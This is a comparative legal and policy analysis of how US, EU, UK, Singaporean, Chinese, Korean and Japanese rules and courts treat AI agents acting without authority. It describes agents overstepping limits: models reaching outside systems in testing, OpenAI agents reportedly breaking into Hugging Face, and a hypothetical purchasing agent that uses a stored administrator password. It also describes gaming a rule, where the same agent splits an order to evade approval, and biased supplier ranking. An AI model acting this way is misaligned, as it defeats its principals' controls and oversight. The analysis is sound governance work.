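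A further order, signed on 2 June 2026, aims to give the federal government access to major new models before release, though its provisions for industry are voluntary. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing up to 30 days for that access in their release plans.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers as internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three layers.

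The companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". Three had disclosed that their models reached outside systems during testing. The wording covers access that the software permitted but nobody intended, so it resembles a rule about authority more than a rule about permissions. But it doesn't specify whose intention counts, and a customer may intend an agent to log into a competitor's system when the developer does not.

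The September text had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to the following, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

- By 31 December 2026: form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027: have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

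The accord's commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord acknowledges that codifying the measures in law may eventually make sense. Until then, a company that misses a deadline faces mainly embarrassment, although a regulator might treat a false public claim of compliance as deceptive. The accord is for companies that train and deploy frontier models, so it offers little guidance to a business that wants to know what it must do before letting an agent it has bought place orders.

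### China's rule on user authorisation

China has the most direct official statement on agents' authority. On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued Implementation Opinions on agents. In the Administration's accompanying interview, *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official listed "unauthorized actions", privacy leaks and loss of control among the risks of agents, and linked these risks to agents' high autonomy and elevated permissions.

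Item 6 of the Opinions, in the translation published with Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, calls for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for the user, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may take alone. Users should keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, and agents must not exceed "the scope of user authorization". For example, a shopping agent might compare prices alone but need authorisation to pay, although the Opinions don't assign particular decisions to each group.

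Under the Opinions, an agent's authority comes from the user, whereas in Singapore's framework it also comes from company policy. Relying on the user makes sense for a personal assistant, but in a workplace an employee might authorise a purchase that the employer forbids, and the Opinions have no rule for this conflict. Item 6 also does not specify whether the developer, the platform or the deployer must keep the agent within its limits.

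The Opinions also propose built-in rules and guardrails and suggest exploring blockchain to make agents' behaviour traceable in important uses. Regulators are to decide which uses to permit in sensitive sectors and can apply filing requirements, testing and product recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. An ordinary purchasing agent would probably fall under this lighter regime.

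The Opinions are a policy plan and set no fines of their own, though existing data and cybersecurity laws still apply. They are also meant to promote the industry. The government wants adoption of agents and similar applications to exceed 70 per cent by 2027, and most of the provisions concern technology, standards and the uses it wants to encourage.

A national standard for connecting agents followed in June. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes a unified identity system intended to cut costs and improve security. Agents authenticate each other before they interact, and their identities determine what they can access. This could help a supplier establish which agent it is dealing with, but the supplier, like the UK's banks, would also need to see the limits on the agent's authority.

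### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It has no separate category for agents, but its definition of AI systems covers varying levels of autonomy and is broad enough to include them. For "high-impact" uses, such as hiring and loan assessment, companies must manage risks, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep records of these measures. The Act at most implies that supervision should prevent AI systems from acting without authority.

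The duties fall on companies that develop AI or offer products and services that use it. A company that uses an agent it bought for its own work may count as a "user" and have none of these duties, even though it decides what the agent can access. If a company fails to arrange supervision, the government can order it to correct the problem, and can fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,000) only if it disobeys that order. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

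Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, businesses are expected to co-operate with government policy, and the government can investigate harmful uses and give advice. The act has no fines and no specific duty to keep agents within their authority. The government's voluntary AI Guidelines for Business give more practical advice and address developers, providers and business users separately. Unlike South Korea's act, they therefore include recommendations for companies that only use AI in their own work.

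### Penalties

The rules that refer most directly to unauthorised action carry no penalty of their own, while the EU can impose the largest fines but regulates such action only indirectly:

| Rules | Who bears the duty | Acting without authority | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers, deployers and model developers | Implied | Generally up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices |
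| California's frontier act | Frontier model developers | Named as evading control, if the risk is catastrophic | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers | Not covered as such | Liability for discrimination by relative fault, under existing law |
| White House Accord | The six signatories | Named as access "in unintended ways" | None |
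| China's Implementation Opinions | No single party | Named as exceeding user authorisation | None of their own |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies that develop or offer AI | Implied | Up to 30 million won |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Businesses that develop, offer or use AI | Not covered as such | None |

For larger companies, the EU's maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €300 million for inadequate oversight of a high-risk agent. It would face no fine under the high-risk rules if its purchasing agent ignored a spending limit, because purchasing isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

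## Court cases and liability for harm and bias

Fines go to the state, so a person harmed by an AI agent has to seek compensation under contract, negligence, discrimination or product liability law. Courts have decided few cases about systems that plan and act on their own. The closest precedents concern a chatbot, a shopping assistant and software that ranks job applicants. In each case, the defendant argued that someone or something else was responsible.

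### The airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the refund.

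In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) of British Columbia's small-claims tribunal ruled mostly for the passenger on the ground of negligent misrepresentation. A customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, that they reasonably relied on it, and that they suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

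Air Canada lost because Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a company with good records of its testing might win on similar facts. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, which left open whether such terms could have protected it. Business Law Today points out that the tribunal is not a court, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The chatbot also only gave information. If it had granted the refund itself, the tribunal would have had to decide whether the chatbot could commit the airline to paying.

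### Agency law, by analogy

Agency law determines whether a human agent's act binds the principal, the person or company for whom the agent acts. An employee has actual authority if the employer's words and conduct give the employee good reason to believe that the employer wants the act. Apparent authority depends on what outsiders can infer from the way the principal presents the agent. If a company gives somebody the title of sales manager, customers may reasonably assume that this person can agree a price, and the company must honour it even if the discount exceeds a limit the company had set privately.

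Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for the harm an employee wrongfully causes in the course of the job, however careful the employer was. A delivery company is liable if its driver runs a red light on a delivery and injures someone, even if it trained the driver well.

These doctrines assume that the agent is a person. The official commentary to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. An AI agent can't agree to act for somebody or owe them loyalty, and it probably can't hold the reasonable belief on which actual authority depends. It also can't commit a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence, because only persons owe duties of care. Strictly speaking, an employer therefore can't be liable for a wrong by the agent. An outsider can sometimes sue a human agent who exceeded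 their authority, but nobody can sue an AI agent, and it has no money to pay damages.

Apparent authority is the easiest of the three to adapt, since it depends on what the principal did and what the outsider reasonably believed. If a hotel limits its booking agent to 20% discounts and the agent offers a guest 30%, a court would probably enforce the booking, because the guest can't see the limit and the hotel chose to put the agent in front of customers. A 99% discount would be different, because a reasonable guest would suspect a mistake. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, whose official comment treats a program as its user's tool, leads to much the same result without an analogy to human agents.

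### Entering a site whose owner objects

An agent may have its user's full approval and still use a system against the owner's wishes. Owners who object have turned to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the CFAA prohibits intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation or in excess of authorised access, and allows lawsuits by people who suffer certain kinds of loss.

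In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer searched a police database in return for money. The Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) when they enter areas closed to them, such as restricted files or folders, but not when they use permitted information for an improper purpose. By that test, an employee who has an agent open restricted payroll files may violate the CFAA, but one who has it misuse a customer list they are entitled to read does not.

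Amazon tested how far the statute covers agents by suing Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for users. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that it did not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store, and Perplexity declined to add an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer told Perplexity to stop using agents "to covertly intrude" into Amazon's websites (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued a few days later.

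On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order based partly on which side is likely to win. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she found that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access and that the users' permission made no difference. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a company kept using Facebook accounts with their holders' consent after Facebook had told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had obtained. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity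 AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and that the user had accessed Amazon, because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. They reached the same result under California's equivalent statute. They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, and worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users of such assistants criminals. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

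The ruling is narrow. The judges decided who accessed the store, but did not hold that a user's consent overrides the owner's objection. They wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for the assistant's actions, and said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

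The result also depends on how Perplexity built the product. If an agent ran on its developer's servers and logged in to Amazon from there, a court might well find that the developer had accessed the store. The user might notice no difference between that design and one that runs on the user's computer, and Amazon would object equally to both. Developers now have a legal reason to route an agent's traffic through the user's computer, though doing so does not show that the site's owner agreed to the access.

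Contract law may serve owners better than the CFAA. LinkedIn failed to stop hiQ from scraping public profiles under the CFAA, but a court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and LinkedIn obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction through a consent judgment. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon's amended complaint of 21 September also relies on contract law. Amazon accuses Perplexity in the complaint of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling covered only the facts then before the court, so new facts could matter.

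Amazon also blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, and showed its users a notice that access by an unauthorised agent breached the conditions they had agreed to. This puts the legal risk on the customer. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog carried McCarthy's analysis, argues that people can't research the terms of every site they visit and that site owners tend to claim more control than they should have. But he also says that Amazon had made its objection very clear, and he asks why the law should not support it. No court has yet given a final judgment in the case.

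### The software supplier as an employer's agent

Discrimination cases raise a similar question about who acted. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and alleges that he was rejected every time. He sued Workday, which was not the employer for any of these jobs, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

US anti-discrimination statutes apply to employers and define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's original complaint because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, according to Proskauer's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*. Mobley then argued that Workday was the employers' agent. "Agent" has its traditional legal meaning here and refers to Workday the company, so the theory doesn't require the software to be a person. Workday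 replied that it performed no function that employers traditionally perform. Workforce Bulletin's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* reports that the EEOC, the federal employment regulator, took Mobley's side.

In July 2024 Lin allowed the agent theory to proceed because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting candidates or moving them forward to interviews. On his account, the software took part in the decision by recommending some people and rejecting others, rather than merely applying the employer's criteria by rote. Under this reasoning, a supplier whose AI agent reads applications and sends the rejections would qualify as the employer's agent more easily than Workday does, though a supplier whose spreadsheet sorts applicants by an exam grade the employer has chosen presumably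 would not qualify.

| Date | Ruling or filing |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Lin dismisses the complaint but lets Mobley amend it |
| July 2024 | The claim that Workday is the employers' agent may proceed; a California claim for aiding and abetting fails |
| May 2025 | Lin provisionally lets applicants aged 40 and over join a collective age claim |
| March 2026 | Lin holds that job applicants can bring age claims without proving intent; she dismisses some California claims and one disability claim, again with leave to amend |
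| June 2026 | Lin refuses to dismiss the amended disability and California claims |
| November 2026 | Workday opposes the proposed class actions and asks Lin to break up the age collective |

The March ruling may not hold everywhere. The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have decided that the age discrimination statute gives applicants no such claim (HR Dive, 2026). In June, Lin questioned Workday's "odd" position that California's civil rights laws did not apply to the California-based company. She thought this position would perversely expose Workday to the laws of all 50 states, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

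More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In its filings of 10 November, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". No court has yet found that its software discriminates or that Workday was in fact an agent.

### What a rejected applicant must prove

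Mobley's main theory is disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Mobley v. Workday* (2025), lists what an applicant must show:

- a significant disparate impact on a protected group;
- the specific employment practice or selection criterion responsible;
- a causal link between that practice and the impact.

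The defendant can then try to justify the practice, for example by showing that a test measures a skill the job needs. An applicant suing a supplier must also prove that employers delegated part of the hiring decision to the supplier.

An applicant usually sees only a rejection email. The employer or the supplier holds the scores, the settings and the results for other applicants, and the applicant may not know whether anyone switched the AI on. Workday argues that each customer enables and configures the features itself, and that two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data. If Judge Lin accepts this, the applicants may have to prove many separate practices instead of one.

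In May 2025 the judge saw the case differently. She held that all the applicants shared a common question, whether the system disadvantages people over 40, regardless of how much weight each employer gave to the results. But she was applying a lenient standard, based mostly on whether the allegations are plausible. She will examine the evidence more strictly when she decides whether to break up the collective.

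Workday told HR Dive that its recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". This is a good defence against a claim of deliberate discrimination but a weak one against a claim of disparate impact, because other information can stand in for age or disability. According to the amended complaint, gaps in employment and patterns of medical leave are commonly correlated with conditions such as cancer and asthma. Only a comparison of outcomes could show whether such proxies affected the results.

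An employer remains liable for its own selection practices even if the supplier is also liable or the employer doesn't understand the software. The employer decides whether to use a ranking and whom to reject, and it can compare the outcomes of its own hiring. The supplier designs the system and is often the only party able to compare outcomes across many employers, which may reveal a bias too small to notice in one company's figures. It makes sense to hold each responsible for the checks it can carry out. Their contract may move the cost of liability between them, though Colorado's new law limits this.

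Private lawsuits matter more now than when the EEOC supported Mobley, because in 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order did not change the statutes, so applicants can still sue.

### California's rules on automated hiring

California has written much of the agent theory into its regulations. Rules from the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. They define an employer's agent to include anyone who performs a traditional employer function on the employer's behalf, such as screening applicants, even if an automated system does all or part of the work. The agent also counts as an employer, so an applicant can bring a claim against the hiring company, its software supplier or both.

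The rules make bias testing relevant to a claim or defence, though they don't require companies to do it. The quality of the testing, how recent it was, what it found and how the company responded are also relevant. An applicant can use a company's failure to test as an argument, and has a stronger one if the company found a problem and ignored it. Employers must keep data from automated systems for four years, which should make it possible to compare outcomes long after a rejection.

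These records help only applicants who can obtain them, usually after filing a complaint or a lawsuit. Applicants still have to prove that the system disadvantaged a protected group. The rules clarify whom they can sue and what evidence counts, but they don't lower the burden of proof.

### Autonomy is no defence in California

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That defence would be a more modern version of Air Canada's argument. The statute therefore covers most of the AI supply chain, from the model developer to the deployer.

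AB 316 does not make these defendants automatically liable. A claimant suing in negligence must still prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the harm. The defendant can still present evidence on causation and foreseeability, or show that someone else was at fault. If an agent deletes a customer's records, for example, the deployer can argue that the customer gave the wrong instruction or that an attacker took control of the agent, but not that the agent acted autonomously.

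The boundary is likely to be hardest to draw around foreseeability. A developer may argue that nobody could have predicted what its agent would do, which is close to arguing that the agent acted autonomously. Courts could separate the two arguments by asking whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, rather than the exact steps. A company that lets an agent delete files can foresee that it may delete the wrong ones, even if nobody can foresee which. If courts required the exact steps to be foreseeable, defendants could use what is in effect the barred defence.

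Foreseeability is also central to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the state filed on 16 November 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot", acknowledging that it was serious without conceding negligence.

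It is unclear how much AB 316 would help the state, because the statute refers to harm to "the plaintiff" and the direct victim of the break-in was Hugging Face. Even if the statute applies, the outcome would probably depend on what OpenAI knew about its agents before the test and which precautions were available. Earlier incidents in which agents left their test environment would therefore be important evidence.

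### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes it easier to claim for some kinds of harm. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, but excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

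To hold a manufacturer liable, the injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to learn or acquire new features after release, so a manufacturer can't automatically disclaim responsibility for what an agent learns later. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by updates within its control or by its failure to supply necessary security updates.

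The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Breach of a mandatory safety requirement can also lead to a presumption, and the EU AI Act's data duties might count as such requirements once they apply.

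Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data, but not for property or data used only for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. If a home agent switched off the heating in January and a pipe burst, the damage would be covered, but the cost of a flight that an agent booked wrongly would not. A manufacturer can also usually escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, which may matter for agents whose behaviour surprises even their developers.

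A company that only uses an agent isn't a manufacturer, though it can become one by substantially modifying the product. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue careless deployers as well, but the Commission dropped it in 2025. Liability for financial losses and discrimination, among the more likely harms from office agents, therefore still depends mainly on other EU rules and national law.

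### Strict liability or negligence

Negligence law makes a company pay for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes it pay however careful it was. The EU directive is close to strict liability but requires a defect, and AB 316 leaves California's negligence law in place.

The best argument for strict liability starts with the victim, who often had no say in whether anyone used the agent and can't see why it acted. To prove negligence, the victim must identify a precaution the company should have taken, which may require logs, test results and expensive experts. The company may reply that nobody knew how to prevent the behaviour. Strict liability puts the loss on the companies that profit from agents and can insure against their mistakes. It also affects both how carefully they use agents and how much. If an agent causes frequent harm even with reasonable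 care, a company that pays for all of it has a reason to use a safer alternative.

The best argument for negligence is that strict liability can discourage the use of an agent that is safer than the people it would replace. Suppose a hospital pays for a nurse's mistakes only when the nurse was careless, but for every mistake an agent makes. It may keep the nurse on a task even if the agent would make half as many mistakes. Under negligence, companies also have a reason to take particular precautions, such as approval checkpoints and good logs, because a company that took them can win its case. If a developer, a deployer and a user all contributed to the harm, a court can divide responsibility according to what each did wrong.

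The choice between negligence and strict liability depends largely on whether courts can determine what reasonable care with an agent is. Courts usually look to industry practice and expert evidence, but the security agencies describe the standards for agents as immature. This favours strict liability for physical injury and for harm to people who never chose to deal with the agent. Negligence is better suited to two businesses that negotiate a contract, because they can price the risk and demand evidence of testing.

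As a compromise based on vicarious liability, a court could judge an agent's act by the standard it would apply to a competent human employee. If the act would have been careless for an employee, the deployer would pay damages, however thoroughly it had tested the agent. A hospital, for example, would face the same test for a nurse and an agent, and an injured patient would not have to explain how the model works. The human standard would be too lenient for tasks that agents do much better than people, so courts would eventually have to raise it.

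The compromise also leaves the deployer to recover its money from the developer when the model was at fault. The EU directive would not help, since it compensates only individuals. A small company may also have had to accept the developer's standard terms, and could end up paying for a fault it had no means of finding or correcting.

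## The frameworks compared on one case

The purchasing agent from the opening example may order up to $5,000 from approved suppliers and needs a manager's approval for anything larger. It split a $9,800 purchase into two orders of $4,900, used a stored administrator password to add a supplier, and regularly ranked young, small suppliers lower. The voluntary frameworks contain guidance against all three acts, but the binding laws mostly don't address them, because they cover other uses of AI or apply only after someone has suffered a particular kind of harm. No regulator or court has ruled on such a case, so the verdicts below are interpretations, except those marked "settled", which follow directly from a framework's wording.

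### Five meanings of "unauthorised"

People who call an agent's action unauthorised can mean at least five things:

- Beyond technical permission: the agent gets round an access control that should have stopped it.
- Against the user's instruction: an employee tells the agent to ask before ordering, and it orders without asking.
- Against the organisation's policy: the action breaks a company rule, even if the user requested it.
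- Without a third party's consent: the agent shops on a website whose owner has forbidden agents.
- Against the law: the agent uses personal data for an unlawful purpose, even if its deployer approved.

IMDA covers the first three. Its definition refers to the agent's "permitted scope or authority", and its examples mention instructions, company policies and procedures. IMDA is less clear about how technical permission relates to authority. Its January text defined an agent's action-space, also called its "authority", as the actions it "is permitted to take". Version 1.5 changed this to the actions it "can take". Read literally, this would mean that nearly everything the software allows is authorised, which contradicts IMDA's example of an agent that skips an approval.

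In their five-country guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mostly use "unauthorised" for access beyond an agent's privileges or beyond the rights of the person making the request. They also want agents' use of tools to match documented security policies, so the guidance covers both permission and policy. They treat a misread instruction as a fault in the agent's behaviour, not a lack of authority.

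Under the UK's payment rules, authorisation depends on the payer's consent. This is closest to the user's instruction, although the payer may be a company. UK financial law also uses "authorisation" for the FCA's permission to do regulated business, an example of the fifth meaning. The EU AI Act has no equivalent term.

US law addresses all five, but in separate rules. Agency law concerns what the principal conveyed through instructions or policy. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) concerns closed systems and owners' consent, and discrimination law limits what a company can authorise at all. An action authorised under one rule can therefore be unauthorised under another.

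### The split order

Both orders were below the limit and went to an approved supplier, so they passed the software's checks. They broke the company's rule if "anything larger" refers to the whole purchase, but not if it refers to a single order. US federal purchasing rules have long forbidden officials to split a purchase merely to stay below a threshold. A similar clause in a company's rules would largely settle the question.

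If the policy covers whole purchases, the split order is clearly unauthorised under IMDA's framework, because the agent skipped a required approval. If it mentions only orders, that verdict depends on the rule's purpose, which is to let a manager see large purchases. In that case, the agent would have used a loophole of the kind the security agencies call specification gaming. The agencies also call for approval of high-impact actions, but the company decides whether $9,800 counts as high impact.

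It is settled that the EU AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply, because purchasing isn't among the listed uses. The FCA's rules for firms don't apply if the buyer is, for example, a furniture maker. If the buyer is a bank, the responsible senior manager would have to show that they took reasonable steps, and it was foreseeable that two smaller orders could get around the limit. The buyer's payment provider could probably treat both payments as authorised, since each came with valid credentials and was below the limit.

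In the US, the supplier could probably hold the company to both orders, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act or by analogy with apparent authority. The company would have trouble recovering money from the agent's vendor. US courts often bar negligence claims between contracting parties for purely financial loss, so the outcome would depend on the company's contract with the vendor. There may also be no loss to recover if the company needed the goods.

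All the applicable frameworks hold the deployer responsible, at least at first. Each of the two order records looks normal, so an investigator would need other evidence to establish what happened. The most important evidence would be the original request for $9,800 of goods, the agent's plan and the timing of the orders. Two orders might be justified if the deliveries were three months apart. A limit on total spending would avoid the need to prove that the orders were connected. Terminal 3, for example, sets a ceiling on its payroll agent's combined bank transfer before each monthly run.

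### The stored password

The password worked, but nobody had given it to the agent for this purpose. Under the five-country guidance this is "privilege compromise", in which an agent "gains more access rights than necessary for its function" (settled). The agencies also advise organisations to replace long-lived passwords and keys with credentials that expire when the job is complete, so the company had made a mistake before the agent did anything.

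IMDA's framework leads to the same conclusion. IMDA lists an agent entering a system outside its work scope as an example of unusual behaviour that may need approval, and its sample controls include letting the user take over when a password must be entered. The words "can take" are weak grounds for arguing that a working password brought the supplier database within the agent's authority, since the same argument would authorise an agent to use any password it found.

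Adding a supplier also undermines the rule on approved suppliers. Every later order from the new supplier looks compliant, because the agent itself put it on the list. A company that discovers the password use has to review those orders too.

The EU AI Act again imposes no duty here (settled). For a UK bank, the consequences could be more serious. Addleshaw Goddard reports that UK regulators consider that their rules on outsourcing and third parties, model risk and operational resilience already apply to AI. If the agent added a supplier of an important service without the bank's usual checks, the bank might breach the outsourcing rules, though it probably wouldn't if the supplier provided something minor, such as stationery.

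The CFAA is unlikely to apply, although the act resembles hacking. The company owns the system, and in the Perplexity case the Ninth Circuit treated an AI assistant as a tool and the user as the person who accessed the site. Here, the user didn't intentionally enter a closed area. The answer could change if another company ran the supplier database and had prohibited agents. If the new supplier's goods injured someone, the buyer could face a negligence claim, and in California it could not use the agent's autonomy as a defence.

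The deployer is again the first to be held accountable, but several parties may have contributed. An administrator stored the password, a product team let the agent read the location where the password was stored, and the vendor may have built an agent that searches for credentials when it gets stuck. None of the frameworks specifies how to divide the blame among them.

The system's log may show only that an administrator added a supplier. The company needs a log that identifies the agent behind the session, and a record of who granted the agent what access. The access record must be complete, because the company has to show that nobody granted this access. If managers sometimes give permission by chat message or in person, a missing entry is weak evidence that they didn't.

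### The ranking of suppliers

The company asked the agent to rank suppliers, and it did so with the tools and data it was given. The ranking is therefore authorised in the first four senses. Whether it is unfair depends on why young, small suppliers come out lower. They may deliver late more often, in which case the ranking reflects a real risk. But the agent may also rank companies higher because more has been written about them online, which is weak evidence of how well they deliver.

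IMDA lists biased vendor selection as a harmful outcome (settled). Its description refers to groups with different "profiles and demographics", which probably includes differences in a company's age and size. But IMDA gives no test for deciding whether a difference is unfair. The security agencies recommend monitoring agents for signs of bias, so a company that did no such monitoring would fall short of their guidance even if its agent was unbiased (settled).

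The binding laws offer suppliers very little:

- The EU AI Act's duties on bias don't cover purchasing (settled).
- The FCA's Consumer Duty protects retail customers, not a firm's suppliers.
- The US employment laws in the Workday case protect job applicants. Section 1981, a federal civil rights statute, prohibits race discrimination in contracts, but the Supreme Court requires proof of intent. A supplier would probably lose even if minority owners ran most of the young firms, unless it could show that race was the reason for the ranking.

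There are exceptions. EU procurement law requires public bodies to treat suppliers equally, so a city council might not be allowed to use a ranking that a private company could. Some small suppliers are sole traders, and information about them is usually personal data. If the agent's ranking effectively decided who got the work, and losing that work significantly affected a sole trader, the GDPR's limits on automated decisions could apply.

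Under Singapore's framework, the deployer is accountable for the ranking, but only as a matter of good practice. A private company elsewhere may not be accountable to anyone outside the company. Even a company that wants to check the ranking may lack the data, because an ordinary audit log records the order placed but not how the other suppliers ranked. The company would need the full rankings over many months, each supplier's price, delivery record, age and size, and the criteria the agent used.

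### The main rules side by side

| | Singapore's framework | Five-country guidance | UK financial rules | EU AI Act | US liability law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | No | No | Yes, though the FCA's guidance on agents adds no duties | Yes; most high-risk duties start in December 2027 | Yes; varies by state |
| Who is addressed | Organisations that deploy agents | Developers, vendors and operators | Regulated firms, their senior managers and payment providers | Providers, deployers and model developers | Parties to a contract, and anyone who may have caused harm |
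| Meaning of "unauthorised" | Outside permitted scope or authority, including instructions and policy | Undefined; mostly beyond the agent's privileges or the requester's rights | A payment without the payer's consent, or regulated business without FCA permission | No such term | Outside what the principal conveyed, or access to a closed computer system |
| Approval rule | Suggested for high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions | Recommended for actions with a high impact or that are hard to reverse | No general rule for agents; payments need consent | No general rule; people must be able to oversee and stop high-risk systems | No general rule; a missing approval can be evidence of carelessness |
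| Logging rule | Recommended; nobody should be able to delete logs | Recommended; agents should not be able to write to logs | General record-keeping rules; managers need evidence of reasonable steps | Automatic logs for high-risk systems, kept for at least six months | No general rule; California employers keep hiring data for four years |
| Who answers for harm | The deployer, with no rule on compensation | Whoever the organisation names | The firm, and a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps | Provider or deployer, through fines | Whoever was at fault; users are generally bound by their agents' contracts |
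| Who answers for bias | The deployer, by implication | Nobody specified | The firm, if retail customers suffer | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | In hiring, the employer and possibly its software supplier |

### Agreements and conflicts

None of the frameworks lets a company shift responsibility to the software. They differ more on how much to expect from deployers and developers. Few published comparisons cover the newer texts. *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, for example, describes Singapore's framework as the only formal one dedicated to agents, which is no longer true. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) contrasts governance by the laboratories that make models with governance by the organisations that control what agents do, and places Singapore much closer to the latter. Singapore's approach suits the split order and the password, since the company set the spending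 limit and stored the password. It suits the ranking less well, because the bias may come from a model the company can't inspect.

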